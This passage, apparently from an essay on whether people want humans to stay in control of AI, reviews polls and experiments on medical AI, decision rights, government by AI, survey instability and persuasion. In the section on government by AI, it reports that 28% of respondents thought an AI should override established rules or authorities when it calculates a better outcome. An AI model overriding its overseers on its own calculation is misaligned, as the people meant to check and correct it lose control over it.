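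Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interpreted the result as a wish for a "second opinion" that reflects a lack of trust in AI. If he is right, most of these people want the human there as protection. But even someone who fully trusts the AI has a reason to choose the combination, because two readers can be safer than one. Suppose the AI misses 5% of tumours, the doctor misses 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can order further tests, together they miss only 1% (5% × 20%). A patient who cared only about surviving might well choose both, despite the extra false alarms.

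The 14% who chose a human doctor alone gave up accuracy, if they believed the premise. That share was 20% in households earning less than $50,000 a year and between 8% and 10% in richer ones. Poorer people may value human doctors more, or they may be less likely to believe the premise.

The question was also about information rather than control. A patient who gets her results from an AI can still decide with her doctor what to do about them, so even the 3% weren't agreeing to let an AI run their treatment.

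### Choosing who decides

Bigman and Gray (2018) asked about decisions themselves in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. They recruited Americans and Canadians through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Several experiments describe a child called Jason who has been hit by a car and will probably be paralysed. Surgery could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr. Jones or a computer system called HealthComp has to decide whether to operate.

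In one version, the surgery succeeds and Jason recovers completely. Participants still thought it less appropriate for HealthComp to have made the decision than for Dr. Jones. The ratings were 2.71 for HealthComp and 3.43 for Dr. Jones on a five-point scale. Bigman and Gray found that people object to machines making moral decisions even when things turn out well. But the objection could still be about safety, because one good outcome doesn't show that letting the machine decide was safe.

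A later experiment gave success rates instead. When 201 participants chose between the two deciders, their answers depended heavily on those rates:

| Success rates | Chose Dr. Jones | Chose HealthComp |
|---|---|---|
| Both 75% | 93% | 7% |
| Dr. Jones 75%, HealthComp 95% | 28% | 72% |

Nearly everyone preferred the doctor when the doctor and the machine had equal success rates. Safety gave them no reason to, so they had some preference for a human decider apart from safety. For most people it wasn't very strong, because they chose the machine when its success rate was 20 percentage points higher. They might still have chosen the doctor if the gap had been 5 points, but the researchers didn't test gaps smaller than 20.

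Even the 93% may not have wanted a human for its own sake. A doctor can explain the decision to Jason's parents and take the blame if it goes wrong, and a success rate doesn't measure either of those. Participants in the other experiments thought machines could barely feel anything, which partly explained their objections. Someone who objects to HealthComp because it has no compassion might accept a machine that had some. When Bigman and Gray gave HealthComp an expressive voice and described its emotions, its ratings hardly changed. But participants didn't really believe it had emotions, rating its capacity for feeling at only 1.95 out of 5.

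When participants read about only one decider, HealthComp's expertise made no detectable difference. HealthComp scored 2.63 with a 95% success rate, slightly below the 2.94 for a doctor with the average rate of 75%. People answered differently when they could see the alternatives together, as in the experiment about the two neighbours' settlement. Most polls on AI ask about one arrangement at a time, so they probably overstate how much people would give up to keep a human in charge.

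People may want human deciders partly for their human reasoning. *Position* (2026) describes a survey in which participants ranked equally accurate AI systems for driving cars and allocating kidneys. Their favourite reasoned like a thoughtful person, was easy to understand and was open to modification. A version that nobody could modify came second, ahead of a system that people could understand and modify but that reasoned like a machine. Participants wanted the ability to modify an AI, but human-like reasoning mattered more to them. Even their wish to modify it may have been for protection, since an AI that is accurate today may develop faults later.

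In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people were wary of moral advice from AI, especially when it was based on utilitarian reasoning (University of Kent, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*). People might therefore object less to an AI that reasoned as they do, even if it gave humans no more control.

### What deciding for oneself is worth

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) measures how much people value control, using a game played for real money. One player holds the right to make a decision that affects her own earnings and a partner's. She can keep this right or pass it to the partner, and she states in advance the minimum effort the partner would have to put in for her to hand it over. Her answer identifies two gambles she finds equally attractive, one in which she decides and one in which her partner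 does.

The researchers then offered her the same two gambles as plain lotteries, with nothing left to decide. Suppose she values the lottery from her own decision at $20 and the one from her partner's at $23. She treated them as equal when the right to decide was at stake, so keeping that right must have been worth $3 to her. Most participants valued the right to decide beyond anything it earned them. This is much stronger evidence than a poll answer, because the experiment removes the practical benefits of control and participants lose money by keeping it.

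*On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) confirmed the finding in France and Japan and tested whether it stemmed from a desire for power, independence from others, or self-reliance. In both countries, only the desire for self-reliance had a significant effect.

That motive may not extend to humanity's control over AI. Ruth relies on herself when she chooses her own pension, but not when a finance minister sets her taxes, so having an AI set them instead would make little difference to her self-reliance. Groups may also value control differently from individuals. In experiments of this kind with teams, those that reached decisions smoothly often placed no measurable intrinsic value on the right to decide, while those that argued placed a very high value on it. Humanity may be more like the teams that argued, but a laboratory team is a poor model of eight billion people.

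### Who should make consequential decisions?

The Rutgers survey covered 5,154 American adults from an opt-in panel in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on matters such as jobs and parole. More would accept AI as an assistant, 34% for hiring and 26% for parole.

The researchers didn't ask respondents to assume that the AI was accurate or fair, so their answers may mainly express a fear of bad decisions. In a survey of 1,099 Americans (YouGov, 2026), 64% said they trusted AI "not much" or "not at all" to make ethical decisions.

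Distrust is probably only part of the explanation, though. In the Rutgers surveys, the share of Republicans who were confident that AI would act in the public interest rose from 45% in late 2024 to 56% in August 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 56% to 44%. Yet in 2026, 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI, compared with 62% of Democrats. At least 13% of Republicans were therefore confident in AI and still wanted it strictly regulated. Some of them may have been confident only because they expected regulation.

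Demand for human control has also risen while AI has improved. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey and found that far fewer people in the later one wanted AI to decide with humans only able to intervene. Hiring was the only exception, where the share rose from 18% to 20%. If people wanted control only until AI became good enough, better AI should have reduced that demand, although people had also seen more of its mistakes by then.

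The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit that consults the public about AI, has come closest to testing whether people want control over collective decisions for its own sake. When it asked people to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% still said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. In every demographic group, at least 45% endorsed the explanation that the decision belongs to humans because humans are the ones it affects, a reason that would apply equally to a perfectly safe AI.

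This is the best evidence that many people want control for its own sake, but it has two weaknesses. The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries through Prolific, and two-thirds of them were under 35, so they don't represent the world's population. It's also unclear what an "accurate" law would be. Whether a scan shows a tumour is a question of fact, but people disagree about what laws are for. A respondent could accept that the AI was accurate and still worry that it would pursue goals she opposed, or that it would change later, when nobody could take its power away.

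In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025), people in the UK read about public services in taxation, welfare or bail, run either by officials or with AI. Descriptions of AI's efficiency raised trust in government but lowered people's sense of control. Both fell sharply when the descriptions mentioned that nobody could fully understand the AI's decisions, that the government couldn't easily stop relying on it, or that citizens couldn't challenge it. However, people can feel less in control without minding it.

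### "Safe" and "controllable"

Pollsters often ask whether companies should wait for some condition before building more powerful AI. A safety condition is different from a control condition, though the two can sound interchangeable. In the scenario where an AI governs everyone in 2045, the AI is safe even though nobody can control it. An AI that perfectly obeys a dictator is very dangerous, despite being controllable.

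In September 2026, 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose a halt to powerful AI systems "until their safety can be evaluated", a condition that doesn't require humans to stay in charge. In an AI Policy Institute poll, 82% agreed with a statement about smarter-than-human AI in which the condition was control. The higher figure doesn't show that people care more about control than safety, because the institute offered only agreement or disagreement, while Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey combined the two conditions in a single answer, "safe and controllable", so anyone who wanted only one had to ask for both. No published poll seems to have asked people to choose between a safe AI that nobody can overrule and a controllable one that is somewhat less safe.

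Fear of harm is clearly a large part of public opinion. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing so. The 52% are hard to classify, because human control is poor protection against other humans. If four in five Americans want human control and about half mainly fear human misuse, at least three in ten must do both, assuming that the polls reached similar populations. These people may value human control for its own sake, but more likely they understand "control" to include stopping people from misusing AI. Neither answer covered an AI that took over without harming anyone, so the question doesn't measure how many people would object to that.

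### Support for government by AI

Some people say they would give up human control altogether. For *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,496 likely American voters aged 18 to 39 in autumn 2025 about three proposals for an advanced AI system.

| Proposed power for the AI | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Control most public policy, replacing most human lawmakers | 41% | 49% |
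| Determine the rights of individuals and families | 36% | 56% |
| Control the world's largest militaries, to reduce deaths in war | 35% | 56% |

A quarter of respondents to a European survey preferred AI to politicians for making policy decisions, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019).

These results are hard to reconcile with a universal wish for human control, but they probably overstate how many people want AI to govern. The Heartland Institute, which co-sponsored the American survey, called its results "stunning" and warned of a dangerous trend, and a lower figure would have weakened that warning. The survey's proposals also left out milder options. When CIP asked how people would most like their community to make decisions, 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them, 8.4% chose a human deciding for them, and 49.7% chose to decide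 for themselves with an AI explaining the issues. The American survey covered young voters and CIP's participants were international, but the gap between 41% and 3.7% is so large that the different answer options must explain much of it.

*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a similar pattern in a German experiment by Starke and Lünich. People consistently considered decisions made entirely by AI illegitimate, and were more willing to accept AI that helped humans decide.

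Many people who would accept government by AI seem to be comparing it with politicians they dislike. In CIP's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives, and 37% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. CIP's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement about better decisions rose slightly with each round of its 2025 surveys. CIP's *Democracy and AI* gives 58% for a comparison with *local* representatives. That figure may come from a separate question, or CIP may have confused it with the figure for trust.

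*Democracy and AI* also reports that 28% thought an AI should override established rules or authorities if it calculates a better outcome. These people seem to want human control only as a means to good outcomes. But few of them are likely to want rule by AI for its own sake either. If honest and competent humans governed them just as well, they would have what they wanted. A preference-based individualist should therefore count them as wanting good government, not as opponents of human control whose preferences cancel out those of its supporters.

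### One's own life and humanity's course

Wanting control over one's own life is different from wanting humans to control decisions that affect everyone. Someone may insist on making every decision about her own life but be happy for an AI to manage the world economy, much as she now leaves interest rates to central bankers. Someone else may let an AI choose her diet, investments and holidays but want people to decide whether humanity settles other planets. Most of the evidence about control for its own sake concerns people's control over their own lives, or decisions about particular people.

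| Question or experiment | What the control is over | Does it remove the safety reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading medical scans (Quinnipiac) | Information about one's own health | Partly |
| The right to decide in a game (Bartling and colleagues) | One's own and a partner's earnings | Yes |
| Dr. Jones or HealthComp, with equal success rates (Bigman and Gray) | One patient's treatment | Mostly |
| Jobs, loans and parole (Rutgers) | Decisions about individuals | No |
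| Rules everyone lives under (CIP) | A society's laws | Partly |
| AI in charge of public policy (Rasmussen Reports) | A country's government | No |
| No smarter-than-human AI without control (AI Policy Institute) | Humanity's course | No |

Even questions about people's own lives don't always measure how much they want control. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80% of respondents said they would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program assigned their tasks and set their schedule. But employees with a human boss don't control these things either. The 80% were rejecting a machine's power over them, perhaps because they expected it to be a bad boss.

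The distinction affects which preferences a theory can count. Parfit's restriction to desires about one's own life and Dworkin's category of personal preferences would both include Ruth's wish to choose her own medical treatment. A wish that humans should still govern the Earth in 300 years is about other people's lives, so it counts only if remote and external preferences do. There is also the least evidence for this wish. CIP's question about rules comes closest to measuring it, but a participant could answer with her own town or country in mind and have no opinion about who should govern in 300 years.

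## How stable are these answers?

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that much of the public answers policy questions without having an opinion. He drew on interviews in which researchers asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had tossed a coin, about 10 in 20 would have.

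Suppose some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else guesses. Half of the guessers will happen to take the same side twice. If *s* is the share of people with a fixed opinion, then

*s* + (1 − *s*)/2 = 13/20, so *s* = 0.3.

On these assumptions, seven in ten people were guessing.

Converse thought that people were guessing rather than changing their minds, because their 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the 1958 answers would have predicted better. The result is what we would expect if some people never changed their minds and the rest answered at random. A question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power fitted this pattern almost perfectly, and Converse estimated that fewer than one in five Americans had a real opinion on it. The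 other questions fitted less well, probably because a few people had changed their minds.

Converse found that answers became less stable as the questions moved from jobs and race to foreign policy. Few subjects are further from everyday life than whether humanity will exist in 300,000 years, so Converse's argument is a reason to be cautious about counting people's preferences on it. But Converse also found that people's loyalty to a political party was far more stable than their opinions on policy. If people feel about humanity roughly as they feel about a party, their judgment that extinction would be bad could be much more stable than their views on how much priority to give to preventing it.

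### Guesses, vague questions and noise

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen reanalysed the same interviews and attributed the inconsistent answers to vague questions. Someone with a firm opinion may read a vague question one way in 1956 and another way in 1958, and so answer differently without changing her opinion. Achen estimated the size of this effect and concluded that it explained nearly all the inconsistency.

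Converse had anticipated the objection that the questions were bad. He found that people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview answered the questions about it much more consistently than other people did. So the questions worked reasonably well for people who had thought about the subject.

In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the dispute, Smith (1981) thought that the line between having an opinion and having none was too sharp, because many people have weak or confused opinions. Smith described experiments in which offering "don't know" as an answer typically raised the share choosing it by 20 to 25 percentage points. When a 1978 survey asked Americans how liberal or conservative they were, 4.7% said they didn't know when that answer wasn't offered, and 22.4% did when it was. The surveys about whether extinction would be bad didn't offer "don't know", and a fair number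 of people would probably have chosen it.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) offer a third explanation. As Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) summarize it in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Ruth may think on Monday of a superintelligence curing her arthritis, and on Tuesday of one locking her out of her bank account. If so, she has reasons both for and against, and a single answer is a poor measure of the balance between them.

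Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, think none of these explanations accounts for most of the instability. They asked people to choose between two options, such as two candidates described by lists of features, and repeated the same choice a few questions later. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people switched. Rewriting poor questions made no clear difference, and neither did asking the same question just before both choices, which should have brought the same considerations to mind each time.

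Jenke and King conclude that some randomness is part of how people make decisions. In one experiment, they told respondents there was a three-in-four chance that Candidate A was better for them and the country, gave them no other information, and asked them to vote in four contests. The best strategy was to vote for A every time, but 45% of respondents voted for A in only some of the contests.

This is good evidence about elections, where most people have some preference to report, but weaker evidence about extinction, which many people have hardly considered. People can evidently feel sure of their answer to a question they have hardly thought about. In the 2018 survey of 395 Americans, about 49 people volunteered in the comments that they rarely or never think about human extinction. Yet the median respondent's confidence in their estimate of the chance of extinction within 50 years was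 80 out of 100.

### How many answers could be guesses?

These explanations can predict the same number of switches but imply different numbers of people with preferences. If 46% of people guess, half of them will switch, which makes 23%. But about 23% will also switch if everyone has a preference and reports it correctly 87% of the time, because 2 × 0.87 × 0.13 is about 0.23. A preference-based individualist would count everyone's preferences under the second explanation, but only 54% of people would have preferences to count under the first.

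Asking people ten times could distinguish these cases, though asking them twice can't. In the first case, 54% of people would give the same answer every time, compared with only about a quarter in the second. Nobody seems to have tried this with questions about humanity's future.

Guessing alone can't explain a lopsided result, though, because guessers choose each answer about equally often. Subtracting the least popular answer's share from the most popular answer's share gives a rough minimum for how many people had some reason for choosing the most popular one. When Schubert and colleagues offered Americans "bad" and "not bad", 78% chose "bad" and 22% "not bad", so at least 56% weren't guessing. The same subtraction gives at least 59% for the three-way question that Coleman and colleagues asked in 2024 (66.1% minus 6.8%).

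So a majority of these two samples probably had a reason for saying that extinction would be bad, though it may not have been a deep one. The subtraction removes people who answered at random, but not those who said "bad" because it seemed the decent thing to say.

### Different wordings and different alternatives

In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked the same 1,007 likely voters eight questions about federal oversight of advanced AI. Support ranged from 59% to 78%. The institute calls the questions "framings" and concludes that support persists regardless of how it asks.

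But the questions were about different policies. The 59% supported government testing for national-security risks, such as help with bioweapons, while the 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation. A voter could consistently support mandatory standards and oppose the government testing, so the 19-point range isn't a wording effect.

The two most similar questions are more informative. In one, 65% supported a formal safety review of advanced AI models before release. In the other, voters chose between such a review and "light-touch oversight", and 68% chose the review. The 3-point gap is smaller than the poll's margin of error, which suggests that opinion on this policy doesn't depend much on whether people are asked about it alone or alongside an alternative.

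Changing the alternative had a much larger effect. The table shows how voters chose between three policies on AI, and between three on data centres in their own community.

| Choice | Advanced AI | Local data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or no AI rules | 63% ban, 17% no rules | 57% ban, 21% no rules |
| Ban or safeguards | 21% ban, 66% safeguards | 38% ban, 47% safeguards |
| Safeguards or no AI rules | 78% safeguards, 8% no rules | 73% safeguards, 6% no rules |

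The ban on more powerful AI was to last only until research had proved such systems safe. The safeguards for data centres included safety requirements for their AI systems and help for workers who need retraining.

The AI Policy Institute found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from unregulated data centres to ones with safeguards. It described the ban in the same words both times. Such a drop can occur even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose Ruth prefers data centres with safeguards to none at all, and none at all to unregulated ones. She will choose the ban over unregulated data centres but reject it in favour of regulated ones.

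Like Ruth, the voters as a whole preferred safeguards to a ban, a ban to no rules, and safeguards to no rules, and they did so on both subjects. If people had chosen at random, the majorities could easily have been inconsistent, with safeguards beating a ban, a ban beating no rules, and no rules beating safeguards. People's preferences here seem fairly coherent, and only the figure that a journalist might report as "support for a ban" varies a lot, depending on the alternative offered.

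A preference-based individualist should therefore count how people rank the possible outcomes and be wary of any single percentage. For example, 73% chose data centres with safeguards over unregulated ones, but not all of them wanted data centres. Both answers allowed data centres, and at least 11% of voters must have chosen safeguards in that question and a ban in the other.

### The pull towards agreeing

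Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them, because agreeing is polite or takes less thought. This could have affected the institute's three questions about human control, which all asked voters to agree or disagree with a statement in favour of control. Between 82% and 86% agreed.

Pollsters could measure this problem with a split-sample test. They would ask a random half of voters whether they agree that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it, and the other half whether they agree that companies should be free to build it before they can control it. If 82% agreed with the first statement and 40% with the second, at least 22% of voters would agree with whichever statement they were shown. No pollster seems to have published such a test for human control of AI.

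*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) partly corrects for people who tend to agree with every statement. Its measure of support for slowing AI down averages people's ratings of three statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Two are in favour, and the third, "I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development", is scored in reverse. Someone who fully agrees with all three gets 7, 7 and 1, for an average of 5. That is above the midpoint of 4 but below the 7 they would get if all three statements were in favour. The same survey's measure of support for banning advanced AI lacks this correction because all three of its statements are in favour.

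In the AP-NORC poll, people rated the importance of human control instead of agreeing or disagreeing with a statement, and about 80% rated it highly. People's tendency to agree with statements is therefore unlikely to explain most of the AI Policy Institute's result.

The institute also asked voters about eight single proposals, such as export controls and protection for whistleblowers, and gave them arguments for and against each one. Support ranged from 55% to 71%, at least 11 points lower than for any of the three statements about control, which came without objections. The proposals also differed in content from the statements, so the gap can't all be attributed to the format. But fewer than 86% would probably favour an off switch if the question included the case against it.

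### "Go extinct" and "be wiped out"

In the 2018 survey, some respondents estimated the chance that humans would "go extinct", and others the chance that humans would "be wiped out". The second phrase sounds more violent, but the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly.

This is mildly reassuring, although the question was about how likely extinction is, not how bad it would be. The violent phrase might affect answers about badness more, because it makes people think of the victims.

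Estimates of the risk are unstable in other ways. The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents gave far lower estimates when they could answer with odds instead of a percentage. In 2017, as part of his online studies of the same subject, Spencer Greenberg asked two groups of more than 200 Americans an identically worded question. The median estimate was 1% in one group and 0.00001% in the other, which is 100,000 times lower. These estimates are beliefs, not preferences, but the required likelihoods that people gave Coleman and colleagues may be just as unstable.

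### Do answers last?

Several pollsters have repeated questions about AI over the years. Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports how many think AI does more harm than good.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
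| More harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| More harm than good, ages 18–29 (Gallup) | – | – | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

Concern in Pew's surveys rose 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading. It has changed little since, even though AI has become far more capable. Gallup's total fell and then returned almost to its starting level.

But a steady total can hide a lot of movement. If 60 people out of 100 want something, and 15 of them change their minds while 15 others come to want it, the total is still 60, although 30 people have switched. In Gallup's surveys, the share of all adults who thought AI did more harm than good was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, but the share among adults under 30 had risen by 17 points. If people under 30 make up a fifth of adults, the share among everyone else must have fallen by 5 or 6 points.

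Between 66% and 70% of people in each of Coleman and colleagues' three samples called human extinction bad. Each sample consisted of different people, so the similar totals can't show whether any one person would give the same answer a month later.

Researchers have to interview the same people again to measure how stable their answers are. In 2026, 1,241 Americans answered the Annenberg Public Policy Center's questions about AI in February or March and again in June or July. The center reports the correlation between people's first and second answers.

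| Question | Correlation |
|---|---|
| How often have you used AI in the past month? | 0.66 |
| Will AI's impact on the US be positive or negative? | 0.64 |
| How much have you heard about AI? | 0.56 |
| Do you support new data centres in your area? | 0.55 |

People's opinions about AI's impact were nearly as stable as their reports of how often they used AI. Converse might have expected a larger gap, since how often someone uses AI is a fact about their own life. The gap may be small partly because the correlation for AI's impact covers only 1,089 people, presumably because it leaves out those who were unsure, who are the most likely to lack an opinion.

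Still, with a correlation of 0.64, many people could have changed their answers in just four months. The share expecting a negative impact fell only from 42% in the first wave to 39% in the second, so changes in one direction must have mostly cancelled out changes in the other.

By contrast, many Americans really did change their minds about data centres, probably in response to events. Opposition rose from 49% to 61%, and the rise was about the same among people the researchers had interviewed twice. Some of the instability on this question is therefore a sign that people are paying attention.

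No panel of this kind seems to have covered human extinction, humanity's long-term continuation or human control of AI. This is perhaps the most important gap in the evidence on stability. It is also one of the cheapest to fill, because Annenberg and other organizations already interview the same people repeatedly and could add a question or two.

### What people mention without a list

People may pick an answer from a list that they would never have thought of themselves. To avoid this, Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, gave people three blank spaces to name the things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. They surveyed 1,452 British adults, recruited through Prolific for the research organization Rethink Priorities, and compared the results with a 2023 YouGov poll in which people could pick up to three causes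 from a list.

| Cause of extinction | Written in a blank space, 2024 | Picked from a list, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear war or weapons | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and similar events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most of Elsey and Moss's respondents filled all three spaces, while YouGov's seem to have picked about two causes each, so every percentage should have been higher in the first column. Nuclear war is lower there, probably because many people just wrote "war", which the researchers counted separately. AI is also lower, but that explanation doesn't apply to it. Apparently, about half of the people who would choose AI from a list either don't think of it without one or think of it and leave it out. Elsey and Moss suggest that some people may have been afraid of looking silly.

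Elsey and Moss cite earlier research with the same method, in which 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people named AI. All these figures are old for this subject, and the share naming AI would very likely be higher today. More recently, Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded 1,087 American adults answering open-ended questions aloud in March and April 2026. But the questions were about AI, so the answers can't show how many people would have brought it up themselves.

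People can care about a danger they rarely think about. A mother may go for years without thinking about her sons being kidnapped, yet she would give almost anything to prevent it. She has this preference even when it isn't on her mind, because of how she would react to the danger. But someone with no preference at all can give a pollster the same answer she would.

The 9% suggests that in 2024, most people's ideas about controlling AI had little to do with extinction, but it doesn't measure how many people want AI under human control. A more relevant open question would ask people what they hope or fear for the next few centuries, without mentioning humanity. Researchers could then count how many people bring up humanity's survival. They might also find that many people had never formed any hope about it.

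### Arguments and persuasion

If answers are unstable, arguments should change them easily. Teaching people to multiply probability by harm did not change their priorities, but reminding people that extinction means having no future, and promising a utopia, greatly changed how many found extinction uniquely bad.

Before and after an event at Harvard in March 2026, audience members estimated the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The event included a talk by Soares and a longer conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (61%) gave the same answer again, 33% gave a higher one and 7% a lower one.

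How much people moved depended on what they had heard before, as Kestin and Soares report.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the familiar group's estimates and the newcomers' before the event. If the familiar group moved less because the arguments had already persuaded them, they should have arrived with higher estimates. The newcomers who chose to attend a talk with an alarming title may have been unusually worried to begin with. Or such arguments may raise people's estimates only for a while. The second survey came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the effect lasts.

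Research on other subjects suggests that much of an effect like this wears off. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI system immediately moved people's opinions by an average of 12.9 percentage points. When the researchers contacted the same people again in September 2026, about a seventh of that shift remained (1.9 points). Human persuaders had initially moved opinions by 7.3 points, but the researchers could no longer detect that effect at the follow-up.

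The way people meet an argument matters as well.

Arguments can also weaken a view without reversing it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI system tried to strengthen or weaken people's opinions on issues such as housing and immigration. The AI made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no sign that it could make them more confident. By contrast, the Harvard audience's average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Their subject was less familiar, and most of those who changed their estimate moved in the direction the speaker wanted.

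If the effect of reminding British respondents about humanity's lost future faded as quickly as the effect of the arguments in the September follow-up, it would shrink from 20 points to about 3. That would not prove that the reminder had created a new preference, because respondents could forget the reminder and still care about humanity's future.

Researchers could test whether people's answers change because they forget the reminder or because their preferences are unstable by contacting the respondents again a few months later and showing the reminder to a random half of them. If its effect had vanished among those who didn't see it again, but those who did mostly gave the same answers as before, their preference would be stable whenever they had the relevant fact in mind. This is close to what Harsanyi meant by an informed preference. If people instead gave different answers each time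 they read the reminder, there would be much less of a preference to count.
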